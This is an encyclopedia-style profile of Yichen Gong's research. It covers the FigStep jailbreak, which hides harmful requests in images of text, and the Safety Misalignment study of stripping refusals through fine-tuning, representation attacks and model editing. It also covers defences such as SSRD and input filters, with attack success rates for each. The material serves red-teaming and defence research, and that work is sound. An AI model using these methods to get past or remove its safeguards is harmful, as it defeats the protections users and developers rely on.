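# Yichen Gong's research on jailbreaks and safety alignment

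## Gong's career and the Tsinghua cryptography group

Yichen Gong is a computer scientist who finished a PhD at Tsinghua University in Beijing in June 2025 and now builds AI agents at the company LiblibAI. Gong is known in AI safety mostly for two papers, both written with colleagues during the PhD, on how the safety training of AI models fails. In *FigStep* (2023), Gong, Ran and colleagues showed that models which accept images would often answer harmful requests presented as text in an image. The attack needs no special access and almost no computing power, so other researchers can easily use it as a test, and the team proposed it as a baseline for that purpose. In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (2025), Gong, Ran and colleagues compared ways to remove a model's refusals altogether and ways to restore them.

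### The basic concepts

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters) until it predicts well what comes next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. The model converts each piece of input into a list of numbers, which researchers call a representation or an embedding.

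A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Typically, an image encoder turns the picture into representations, a connector converts these into the kind the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the picture and text together and writes the answer. The language model is usually an off-the-shelf one that has already been trained to refuse harmful requests. Gong and colleagues suspected that this was a weak point, because the refusals came from training on text and developers had released most of the popular open models without rigorously assessing the safety of the assembled system.

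Safety alignment is the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developers intend. Developers filter toxic and private material out of the training text. They then train the model on example instructions with good answers, and use people's judgments of its output to improve its behavior further. Before release, they may also attack their own model to see which attacks still work. These steps don't reliably remove what the model learned from its original training text. According to FigStep, the ability to answer a forbidden question may still be there, "merely locked in a 'jail'".

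Hence the word jailbreak: an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, without changing the model. The FigStep authors also give a formal definition. Suppose a perfect judge $O$ looks at a harmful request $Q^*$ and a response, and returns 1 if the response does what the request asked for and 0 if it does not. Write $M(Q)$ for the model's response to an input $Q$. A jailbreak turns $Q^*$ into a new input $Q^{\text{jail}}$ such that

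$$\Pr[O(Q^*, M(Q^{\text{jail}})) = 1] > \Pr[O(Q^*, M(Q^*)) = 1].$$

The definition uses probabilities because models answer with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. An attack counts as a jailbreak if it does better than simply asking, so a high success rate is not very informative without knowing how often the model answers the plain question. Nobody has a perfect judge, so in an actual experiment a person, a fixed rule or another model has to stand in for $O$. This stand-in is the safety evaluator, and a lenient one will make the same attack look stronger.

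The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get an answer the safety evaluator classifies as harmful. If 50 out of 500 requests get such an answer, the ASR is 10%.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. People mostly do it for harmless reasons, to fit a general model to a particular job. But it can damage the model's refusals because it changes the parameters they depend on. Anyone who can send a model a message can try a jailbreak, but fine-tuning requires either a copy of the model or a service that will fine-tune it on request. Of Gong's two first-author papers, FigStep presents a jailbreak, and the later one studies "safety misalignment", its term for breaking a model's safety alignment, mainly by changing the model's parameters.

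### From Beihang to LiblibAI

Gong studied software engineering at Beihang University, also in Beijing, from September 2014 to June 2018. While there, Gong won a grand prize in the 2017 China Software Cup, a competition of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Beihang's award for student innovator of the year. Gong then did a PhD in Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology from September 2018 to June 2025. In spring 2025, the Internet Society gave Gong a fellowship for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), which published the Safety Misalignment paper that year. FigStep also appeared in 2025, as a talk at AAAI, a large general conference on AI.

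Gong then worked on graphical user interface (GUI) agents at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, from July 2025 to March 2026. These agents are models that read the screen of a phone or computer and operate it by tapping, scrolling and typing. Gong has been an AI agent engineer at LiblibAI since March 2026.

The first report on UI-Venus, Ant Group's family of GUI agents, came out in August 2025. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (Venus Team, 2026) described a successor that completed 77.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard test on simulated phones. The team trained separate models for locating things on a screen, for websites and for phone apps, then combined their parameters into a single model (model merging). Gong is one of many authors on both reports. The 1.5 report lists Gong as a contributor but not a core contributor, so it is hard to say which parts are Gong's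 work.

A newer paper is more clearly Gong's. *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, April 2026) presents a test for phone agents and lists Gong as joint first author and a corresponding author. Gong's own list of publications does not include it, but the name, employer and team all match, so this is almost certainly the same person. The test has 149 tasks across 27 apps, built around what users want rather than what each app can do. Some instructions are vague. Others conflict with what is on the phone, such as a request to delete all three notes in a folder that holds four, and a good agent should respond to these by stopping to ask.

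Leading agents scored around 50 percentage points lower on it than on AndroidWorld. Twenty of the tasks also have four variants each: the instruction in Chinese, the instruction reworded in English, the screen in dark mode, and a tablet in place of a phone. Even the strongest agents had almost no success under these variations. Though not safety research in the same sense as the two earlier papers, this work addresses a similar question, whether a model's behaviour stays the same when only the form of the input changes. In FigStep too, it often did not. In September 2026, *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (Venus Team, 2026) cited the result as evidence that agents remain brittle, while presenting a version that also works on desktop computers.

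### The people behind the papers

Most of Gong's main co-authors on the safety papers belong to, or trained at, Tsinghua's Institute for Advanced Study. The senior figure among them is Xiaoyun Wang, a cryptographer known for breaking hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, its fingerprint. Digital signatures sign this fingerprint instead of the whole file, so if someone can produce two different files with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on one is also valid for the other. According to Tsinghua University's *WANG Xiaoyun*, she found collision attacks on five popular hash functions, including MD5 and SHA-1, which were then widely used across the internet. The main papers date from 2005. She later led the design of SM3, the Chinese standard hash function, and since 2006 she has worked on encryption meant to withstand quantum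 computers. The World Academy of Sciences' *Wang Xiaoyun* lists her as C.N. Yang Professor at the institute and president of the Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research.

Anyu Wang is also a cryptographer at the institute. The *Anyu Wang 0001* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2015 PhD from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Much of Anyu Wang's recent work with Xiaoyun Wang concerns homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

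Tianshuo Cong and Xinlei He bring the experience with machine learning. Cong completed a PhD in mathematics at the institute under Xiaoyun Wang in 2023 and stayed in her group as a postdoctoral researcher through at least March 2024. Cong's interests include trustworthy machine learning and lightweight cipher design. Xinlei He has been an assistant professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) since early 2024 and works on the security, privacy and safety of machine learning. Anyu Wang and Cong are the corresponding authors of FigStep.

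Delong Ran has worked more closely with Gong than anyone else on the list. The two are equal first authors of FigStep, and Ran is second author of the Safety Misalignment paper. FigStep lists Ran at Tsinghua's Institute for Network Sciences and Cyberspace. Ran's current position is not on public record, but csauthors.net's *Delong Ran* page lists another paper, from July 2025, on whether an outsider can tell which examples someone used to fine-tune a language model.

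Sisi Duan is the outlier. In *Sisi Duan, 段斯斯*, she describes herself as a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study whose interests are distributed systems security, blockchain and applied cryptography. Much of her work is on how networked computers can agree when some of them fail or send false information. Of the 51 full conference papers she lists, only FigStep is about language models.

Gong was also a co-author, further down the author list, of two more papers the group wrote in 2024. *JailbreakEval* is a toolkit for judging whether a jailbreak has worked, and *Have You Merged My Model?* tests whether a developer can still prove ownership of a model after someone has merged it with others. The table below gives each person's place in the author order, according to dblp's *Yichen Gong* page.

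| Author | FigStep | Safety Misalignment | JailbreakEval | Merging study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yichen Gong | 1 (joint) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Delong Ran | 2 (joint first) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tianshuo Cong | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Anyu Wang | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Xiaoyun Wang | 8 | 6 | – | 9 |
| Xinlei He | – | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Jinyuan Liu | 3 | – | 2 | 5 |
| Sisi Duan | 7 | – | – | – |
| Conglei Wang | 4 | – | – | – |
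| Jingyi Zheng | – | – | 4 | – |
| Zesen Liu | – | – | – | 3 |
| Qi Li | – | – | – | 7 |

Anyu Wang's website includes Duan in its recommended citation for the Safety Misalignment paper. This looks like a mistake, perhaps copied from the FigStep citation. Neither dblp nor Gong lists Duan as an author, and she does not list the paper as her own, although she lists a different one from the same NDSS conference.

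### How the work moved into AI safety

The earliest research paper Gong lists is FigStep, which came out in November 2023, five years into the PhD. It is unclear what Gong worked on before that or why Gong chose this subject, and no thesis, talk or interview has turned up in which Gong explains the choice. The closest thing to a stated purpose is in FigStep, where Gong and coauthors wrote that they wanted to give others a convenient way to test vision-language models and to help developers build safety alignment that covers images and text together.

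AI safety research probably reached the group through Cong. From August 2021 to January 2023, Cong was a visiting student at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany, under Yang Zhang, who was also He's doctoral adviser. Cong and He wrote papers together there on attacking and protecting machine learning models. One from 2022 was about putting a hidden ownership mark into a trained image model, a topic quite close to that of the later merging study. Cong became a postdoc at Tsinghua in July 2023 and by August had released a technical report on attacks against language models. FigStep followed in November. It does not list He as an author, but all three later papers do. This account is an inference from dates and author lists, and nobody in the group has told the story this way, but it fits better than the idea that the cryptographers moved into AI safety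 on their own.

The security background shows in how the papers work. *FigStep* has a section setting out the adversary's goal, knowledge and capabilities, which is how security researchers normally open an attack paper. Its formal definitions rely on "oracles", idealised judges of a kind familiar from cryptography. Three of Gong's co-authors on the 2025 conference version also belong to the National Financial Cryptography Research Center, but Gong does not, and the conference put the paper in its natural language processing track. "Cryptographers working on AI" is therefore a fair description of the senior authors but fits Gong only loosely.

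Bibliographic databases fill the gap before 2023 with other people's work. The dblp page for Yichen Gong, as it stood on August 27, 2025, combines several researchers of that name. It includes papers from 2017 and 2018 on reading comprehension and on language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), one of them written with Samuel Bowman. Gong claims none of these papers, which date from Gong's undergraduate years at Beihang. Because Bowman later became a well-known AI safety researcher, a reader could easily mistake the paper with him for an early link to the field. The page also lists a 2020 paper on text editing, a 2022 paper on speech recognition and a 2024 paper on the statistics of time-delay systems, none of which are on Gong's own list. A second database page, csauthors.net's *Yichen Gong*, repeats most of these errors and puts the UI-Venus report alongside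 the reading-comprehension work. Publication and citation counts for Gong taken from such pages are likely to be too high.

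## FigStep: harmful requests written inside images

Gong and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model still refuses harmful requests once an image encoder is attached. The connector between the two is trained to preserve the meaning of pictures, so a photo of a dog reaches the language model as something close to the word "dog". But that training doesn't teach the model to refuse a harmful picture as it would refuse harmful words. FigStep tests for this gap by putting the harmful request in a picture of text and keeping the typed message harmless.

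### The experiment

The team first built SafeBench, a set of 500 harmful questions. They chose ten topics from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each, and checked by hand that the questions broke the policies. Seven topics are things like malware, fraud and hate speech, and the other three are tailored legal, financial and health advice. The team left out child abuse for ethical reasons.

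They then put the questions to six open models, both as typed text and through FigStep. They tried each question five times and counted it as a success if at least one answer was harmful. People judged all 66,000 answers in the study because the team considered the automatic judges of the time too unstable.

| Model | Language model inside it | ASR, typed question | ASR, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
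| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Vicuna-1.5 | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Vicuna-1.5 | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | Llama-2-Chat | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | Vicuna | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | Vicuna | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | Vicuna-1.5 | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The Llama-2 row is the most informative, because Meta had worked hard on that model's refusals and they mostly held against typed questions. The larger Vicuna version of MiniGPT-4 rarely refused even typed questions. CogVLM appeared the safest of the six on typed questions mostly because, when given no picture, it tended to reply that the image didn't contain the information. Its jump of almost 79 points, the largest in the table, is therefore weak evidence about safety alignment.

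Allowing five attempts per question is generous. On a 50-question subset, a single attempt succeeded for 82% of questions on the larger LLaVA, but for at most 60% on CogVLM and the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4.

The advice topics also complicate the averages. The Llama-2-based model answered 67% of those questions when they were typed as text, so it had hardly any safety alignment there to break. The attack looks stronger without them, since the ASR on the other seven topics rose from 5% to 77%.

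A bigger worry is what counted as harmful. On the 50-question subset, an automatic judge put FigStep's success rate on LLaVA at 72%, while human reviewers had put it at 92%. The team attributed the difference to mistakes by the judge. In their example, LLaVA responded to a request for a legal contract with a generic outline of how to draft one and a recommendation to consult a lawyer. The human reviewers counted this as a successful jailbreak and the judge did not. It isn't obvious that the judge was wrong. But even by the judge's scores, FigStep succeeded far more often than typed questions, which had a success rate of only 18% on the same model.

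### Why it worked

Gong and colleagues explained the result by saying that the connector aligns images with text in meaning but not in safety, and they had two main pieces of evidence for this.

One test compared FigStep with the same words typed as text. On the 50-question subset, the typed version had an attack success rate of 60% on LLaVA, 30% on the Llama-2-based model and 0% on CogVLM, compared with 92%, 90% and 82% for FigStep. The CogVLM result should probably be set aside because that model struggled with any input that lacked a picture. The results for the other two models are good evidence that they were less likely to refuse harmful words when those words appeared in an image.

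The other evidence came from the models' internal representations. The team wrote harmless questions on three of the topics and plotted the representations of these and the harmful questions in two dimensions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups as text but overlapped as images. In CogVLM they overlapped in every format. This fits the explanation, but a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the full representation, and the team didn't test whether separating the groups again would restore the refusals.

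Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that safety alignment can't detect text in images. When they put the plain question in an image and asked the model to answer it, the ASR was 0% on LLaVA, 26% on MiniGPT-4 and 4% on CogVLM. Typing the question worked much better on LLaVA, with an ASR of 32%. The authors wrote that the image version triggers the model's safety alignment more easily, which shouldn't happen if alignment can't detect the text. The wording of the task around the image evidently mattered a great deal too.

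The comparison also lacked a control, since the typed version came with no image. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (September 2026) reports that attaching a blank image made three commercial models refuse more. Refusals of harmless but borderline requests rose by 23 to 51 points, and attack success on harmful ones fell by 5 to 18. It is unknown whether the 2023 models behaved the same way. If they did, the mere presence of an image would have made FigStep less effective, so it couldn't explain the attack's success.

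Later work supplied some of the missing causal evidence. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that adding an image moves a model's representations away from the range its language model was built to handle, and that moving them back restored much of the safety alignment. According to *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), the shift puts most inputs with images on the side that the language model treats as safe, whether they are safe or not. Both papers are about images in general rather than pictures of text, but they support the idea that the overlap in FigStep's plots was not just an artefact.

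A rival explanation is that the language model lost its safety alignment during fine-tuning on image tasks. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) used text-only prompts to compare vision-language models with the language models they were built on. LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse 26.5% of the unsafe questions in one test, against 9.5% for the original Vicuna. Fine-tuning on image tasks had weakened its refusals even on text-only questions, and removing harmful examples from the training data only partly fixed this.

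Forgetting probably explains some of LLaVA's weakness, but it can't explain that of the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4, whose developers trained only the connector and left the language model unchanged. That model still went from 23.8% to 82.6%, so something about putting requests in images must have mattered.

Gong and colleagues wrote of an intrinsic limitation in text-only safety alignment, but that doesn't mean only training on images can fix the problem. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) tested text-only "unlearning", which trains a model away from harmful answers, and found that it protected against attacks combining images and text better than unlearning with images did. On LLaVA-1.5, it brought the success rate of those attacks below 8%. Text-only training can evidently carry over to images, at least when it changes what the model will write and not just which typed requests it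 recognises.

*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025) offers the explanation that fits most of this evidence. It argues that a model's original training teaches it to understand a much wider range of inputs than its safety training covers. An attack works when the model can read the input but the input doesn't resemble anything it learned to refuse. This would explain why the plain question in a picture often failed while FigStep succeeded, and it predicts that the weakness should shrink as developers widen the safety training.

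### The first defences, and the disclosure

Gong and colleagues tried three defences, none of which helped much. They first used software to read the text in the images and passed the result to a filter. The software detected text in 89% of cases, but one filter flagged only 40% of the extracted requests as harmful and another only 30%. The filters may have missed some requests because SafeBench includes advice questions, such as whether to sell a stock, that don't look toxic.

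They also added an instruction telling the model to check images for harmful text. This lowered the ASR from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but left it at 92% on LLaVA. Adding visual noise lowered the ASR by only 4 points on MiniGPT-4 and 6 on CogVLM, and not at all on LLaVA. The noise also made all three models slightly worse at answering ordinary questions about pictures.

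OpenAI's models of the time did better, though not well. OpenAI had said that GPT-4V used a text-reading tool to catch harmful images, but FigStep still succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 18% for typed questions. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 28% for typed questions and 48% for FigStep. A variant that spread the text over several images, so that no single one looked harmful, reached 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o. These models are now long out of date, but the results support the paper's argument that an external filter gives only temporary protection if the model itself stays vulnerable.

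Before submitting the paper, the team sent the method and results to OpenAI and to the developers of LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM. They end the paper by calling it "dangerous and irresponsible" to release vision-language models without strict safety alignment across text and images.

This is most persuasive for open models, because anyone who runs one can switch off the filters around it, leaving only the model's own refusals. It is less clear how much danger the six models in the study added. They were small, and on average they already answered 45% of the harmful questions when someone typed them, so the developers of several of them needed to address text requests first.

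### Later defences and newer models

FigStep became a baseline, as its authors wanted. garak, an open-source tool that runs known attacks against language models, has two FigStep tests, one using the full SafeBench and the other using the 50-question subset, though neither runs by default. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, uses FigStep as one of its sources of jailbreaks.

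Researchers have also used FigStep to test better defences. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, the first public set of safety training examples that combine images and text. It has only 2,000 training images, but fine-tuning on it cut the success rates of several attacks to nearly zero in many cases. In *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, training on images like FigStep's cut FigStep's ASR on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 48% to 2%, and training on a more varied kind of text in images cut it to 8%. The protection carried over only partly to a different family of image attacks, as the coverage explanation predicts.

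A result from September 2026 is more surprising, because the training contained no safety examples at all. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, trained models to obey the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicts with them. The conflicts were about harmless matters such as the format of an answer, and some of the users' requests appeared as images. All the trained versions also got a written set of safety rules when tested. FigStep's ASR on the small Qwen3-VL-4B changed as follows:

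| Defence on Qwen3-VL-4B | FigStep ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Safety rules only | 13.8% |
| Rules and text-only training | 9.8% |
| Rules and image-only training | 8.5% |
| Rules and mixed training | 0.0% |

The ASR on the larger 8B model started at only 4.2%, and the safety rules alone reduced it to zero. A similar instruction had not helped LLaVA in the original study. The newer model could evidently follow a rule about text in images when given one.

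*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) describes a defence that needs no new training and acts only when the model is in use. It lowered FigStep's attack success rate from 28.0% to 10.5% on Qwen3-VL-2B and from 17.5% to 5.8% on Kimi-VL, and the models remained almost as useful on ordinary tasks.

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of FigStep results on recent models. The attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 15.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 24.3% on ByteDance's Doubao. It succeeded more often on the five open models, with rates from 28.3% on Gemma 3 to 51.3% on GLM-4.1V.

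Jia and colleagues used different questions from the original paper and counted an answer only if it was harmful, did what the request asked and gave enough detail, so comparing these figures with the original 82.5% doesn't show how much safer models have become. By their standard, FigStep succeeded only 15.5% of the time even on LLaVA-1.5, which the original paper also tested. Comparisons between models within their study are more reliable, and they show a large gap between the best commercial models and the open ones. FigStep was also no longer the strongest attack. One that disguises the request and spreads it across image and text reached 15.3% on GPT-5 and 50.7% on Gemini.

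Text in an image is apparently no longer more dangerous than typed text, on average. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models the same harmful requests in both forms, with the same six kinds of framing and the same accompanying pictures. The typed versions succeeded 50.7% of the time and the image versions 40.6%. Some of the difference came from models misreading the images, but excluding those cases still left rates of 50.9% and 42.3%. The framing mattered far more, with success rates differing by over 40 percentage points between the most and least effective kinds.

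This means that "images bypass safety alignment" is no longer a good general description of these models. It doesn't refute FigStep, which always combined an image with a particular framing, and whose own plain-question test was consistent with this finding.

Li, Zhang and colleagues offer a likely reason in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026). They showed ten open models harmful text inside images, together with a neutral typed question, and the models refused 62% to 100% of the time. The lowest figure was for GLM-4.1V, which also did worst against FigStep in the previous benchmark. These rates are somewhat inflated because the test used only requests that models usually refuse as text.

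The team then looked for the units inside each model that drive refusals. They found an average of 88 for text, less than 0.01% of the total, and switching these off cut refusals of typed harmful requests by 43 points on average. They found at most nine for images, and switching those off had hardly any effect on such requests. Li and colleagues suggest that a newer model refuses harmful text in a picture because it reads the words and its text-based refusals take over, even though it has learned little about harmful images themselves.

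If so, models should find pictures with no harmful words harder to handle, and the same ten models did refuse only 10% to 93% of the time when the picture showed something harmful without spelling out the request. *Reading Scene States* (2026) tested a related weakness in eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. It paired 75 pictures of situations with questions about what they showed, so that a model had to interpret the scene to see that helping would be harmful. The average attack success rate was between 57% and 62%, whether the picture was the original or redrawn as a pencil sketch, an oil painting or pixel art.

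## Safety Misalignment: how fine-tuning removes refusals, and how to restore them

In the Safety Misalignment paper, Gong and colleagues turned from jailbreaks to attacks that change the model itself. They consider these more dangerous because the altered model answers harmful requests without a specially crafted input. One person can also alter a model once and share it. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

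How much an attacker can do depends on who controls the model. Anyone can download an open model and change its parameters or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions that come before the user's message). The developer can add defences only before release. With a closed model, an outsider can at most upload training examples to the developer's fine-tuning service, without choosing how the training works. The developer can screen those examples and later repair or withdraw the resulting model.

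The paper builds on two findings from 2023. Yang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on only 100 harmful examples could break the safety alignment of models with various architectures. Qi and colleagues found that ten could be enough, and that ordinary users could weaken a model's refusals by accident with harmless data. Each team used its own data and measures, which made it hard to compare attacks or defences, so Gong and colleagues put them all through the same test.

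### The experiment and its score

The team chose three open models of about seven billion parameters whose developers had taken different approaches to safety. Meta trained Llama-2 on example answers and then on human judgments of its output. Beaver's safety alignment came only from human judgments and Mistral's only from example answers. Mistral's developers put little emphasis on safety.

They asked each model 50 questions from StrongREJECT, a public set of requests that a responsible model should refuse, and had another model judge the answers. Without a system prompt, the ASR was 2% for Llama, 40% for Beaver and 64% for Mistral. One answer changes the ASR by two percentage points, so small differences mean little. To check that a model was still useful, they averaged its accuracy (ACC) on three tests covering sentence completion, common-sense questions and elementary science.

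They then combined the two measures into a misalignment score:

$$\text{score} = \text{ASR}^{0.3} \times \text{ACC}^{0.7}$$

The form comes from economics, where the Cobb–Douglas function multiplies labour and capital to estimate output. Because the score is a product, a model that is harmful but useless can't score well. Llama's ASR was 2.0 and its ACC was 68.5 before fine-tuning, so its score was $2.0^{0.3} \times 68.5^{0.7} \approx 23.7$. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, its ASR was 88.0 and its ACC was 68.2, so its score rose to $88.0^{0.3} \times 68.2^{0.7} \approx 73.6$.

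The score is easy to misread. Mistral scored 70.9 before any attack, almost as high as the broken Llama, because it was capable and seldom refused. Changes in the score are also hard to compare. In one run Mistral's ASR rose by 28 points and its score by only 8.7, while in another Llama's ASR rose by 40 points and its score by 33.2. Reading harmfulness and ability separately is safer. *TamperBench*, a later and larger comparison by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), used the simpler method of counting only attacks that reduced a model's ability by at most a tenth, then reporting how harmful the model had become.

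### What removed the refusals

Changing the system prompt mostly had little effect. Llama's ASR fell to zero under every prompt the team tried, including three that other researchers had written to make models misbehave. The exception was Mistral, whose ASR rose by 26 points under one of those three prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with example answers, did the most damage. Training on harmful answers raised Llama's ASR to about 90% and left its ability almost unchanged. Ten examples could be enough, but a different set of ten raised the ASR by only 6 points under the same training method. Ten examples on a single topic also raised Llama's ASR on other topics by 53 to 68 points, which suggests that its refusals on different topics depend on something they share.

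In the paper's conclusion, Gong and colleagues wrote that these attacks are not very sensitive to training settings, but in their conference talk they said that fine-tuning attacks are sensitive to them. The results support the talk, since badly chosen settings could ruin a model's ability or leave the attack success rate (ASR) near zero.

The team's own attack, the Self-Supervised Representation Attack (SSRA), changes how a model represents harmful requests so that they resemble harmless ones. It reached 83% on Llama, close to supervised fine-tuning, without training on any harmful answers. Defenders therefore can't assume that an attacker needs harmful answers. But SSRA requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't threaten closed models.

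Model editing, which tries to rewrite particular pieces of a model's knowledge, was uneven. It worked on Llama but not on Beaver or Mistral, and it often damaged their abilities. The team later repeated the four kinds of attack on three more models, where editing did much better:

| ASR | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Changed system prompt | 0.0% | 17.3% | 25.3% |
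| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.3% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| SSRA | 82.7% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| Model editing | 64.7% | 54.7% | 74.0% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data had a smaller effect. The team fine-tuned the three original models on 1,000 mathematics problems, which raised Llama's ASR by 8 points and Mistral's by 16 or 26, depending on the training method. Llama's increase is only four questions out of 50, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with what Qi and colleagues had found. A company that offers fine-tuning therefore has reason to check its honest customers' models too.

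### Filters and detoxification

A fine-tuning service can try to filter out harmful examples before training. The team tested four filters, which usually recognised more than 90% of safe text but were much less reliable on harmful text. OpenAI's moderation service was good at spotting toxic web comments but far worse with harmful requests or answers. GPTFuzz did well only on answers, and two versions of Meta's LlamaGuard did poorly on all three types of text.

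A filter may catch most of an attacker's data and still let through enough to break the model's safety alignment. The team collected ten harmful examples that had passed both OpenAI's filter and LlamaGuard, and fine-tuning on them raised Llama's attack success rate by 63 points. Ten missed examples from another dataset raised it by 21 points.

Detoxification is meant to remove harmful knowledge or behaviour before release, which makes it one of the few options for an open model. The team tried two unlearning methods and one model-editing method. The editing method cut Mistral's ASR from 64% to 8%, but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples then raised it to 82%. The same fine-tuning raised Llama's ASR from 0% to 91%.

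Gong and colleagues point to one exception, a version of Mistral that was no more harmful after the attack than the original model. But unlearning had lowered its ASR to 34%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 64%, so the attack still undid the benefit. Detoxification held up better against SSRA. For example, the edited Mistral's ASR stayed at 12%. This offers little protection, though, because an attacker with the parameters can choose the stronger attack.

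### Restoring refusals with SSRD

The team's own defence, Self-Supervised Representation Defense (SSRD), repairs a model after fine-tuning. It suits closed models, whose provider still has both the original and the fine-tuned version. It works like this:

1. The provider takes 50 harmful requests, runs them through the original model and records its representation of each one.
2. After a customer has fine-tuned the model, the provider runs the same requests through the new version and records those representations too.
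3. The provider calculates how far the representations have moved on average.
4. The provider adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to reduce that distance, then measures again and repeats.

The quantity to reduce is

$$L_{\text{SSRD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(e_i, e_i^{o}),$$

where $n$ is the number of requests, $e_i$ is the fine-tuned model's representation of request $i$, $e_i^{o}$ is the original model's, and $d$ is the distance between them, based on the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. If $L_{\text{SSRD}}$ is zero, the fine-tuned model represents all the requests exactly as the original did. The hope is that it will then refuse them, and others like them, as the original did.

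SSRD needs no example answers, harmful or safe. The team compared it with ordinary re-alignment, in which they fine-tuned the damaged model on 1,000 requests paired with safe answers. The table gives each model's range of ASRs across four harmful fine-tuning runs.

| Model | Original | After the attack | After ordinary re-alignment | After SSRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 42–90% | 64–67% | 0–26% |
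| Beaver | 40% | 80–90% | 40–62% | 21–40% |
| Mistral | 64% | 80–96% | 75–78% | 81–85% |

SSRD's best result was on a Llama model whose attack success rate (ASR) it brought from 90% back to 0%. On another Llama, it reduced ASR only from 86% to 26%. It failed on Mistral, whose ASR stayed 17 to 21 points above the original, and ordinary re-alignment did better there. Gong and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weak original safety alignment. That is plausible, since SSRD can only copy the original model's representations, and Mistral's often didn't lead to a refusal. SSRD worked well on the three later models, bringing Llama-3-8B from 86% back to its original 6%.

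SSRD's advantage was clearer after the harmless mathematics training. It brought Llama's ASR from 10% down to 2% or 4% and kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics. Ordinary re-alignment raised the ASR to over 60% and left Llama much worse at mathematics than before any fine-tuning. That makes it a weak baseline, so the comparison may overstate SSRD's advantage. On Mistral, ordinary re-alignment again restored more refusals than SSRD did, but it roughly halved the model's mathematics score.

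The team also attacked and repaired the models three times in a row. The attacks gradually became less effective, and SSRD kept working on Llama and Beaver. But each round used the same attack, so this doesn't show how well SSRD would work against an attacker who designed the training data to survive it.

SSRA and SSRD use harmful requests from FigStep's SafeBench dataset. Their underlying idea also came from FigStep, which Gong and colleagues cited in the talk for the observation that models represent safe and unsafe requests in separate regions. FigStep had only shown that the two groups overlapped when refusals failed. Safety Misalignment later moved the representations on purpose, and refusals disappeared or returned depending on the change. This is much better evidence that the separation matters, though it comes from text-only models, and retraining may have changed other things.

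### Whether defences have improved

Refusals can still be restored after fine-tuning removes them, but not reliably. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared six fine-tuning methods for both removing and restoring refusals. They tested four newer models, partly on SafeBench questions, but didn't try SSRD.

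Their best repair method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. On Llama 3.1, it cut the share of unsafe answers by up to 76 percentage points. But it had almost no effect after two of the six attack methods, and it reduced the model's ability by 4 to 12 points. The choice of repair method evidently matters a lot, which is another reason to be cautious about the finding that SSRD beat one version of ordinary re-alignment.

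Fine-tuning doesn't break every model equally easily, since Google's Gemma 2 resisted five of the six attack methods. Some attempts to re-align it after a failed attack made it less safe, much as ordinary re-alignment had done to Llama in the earlier paper. Zhang and colleagues ran five rounds of attack and repair on Llama 3.1. The attacks grew weaker, as Gong and colleagues had found, but the repairs did too, and the model became less capable.

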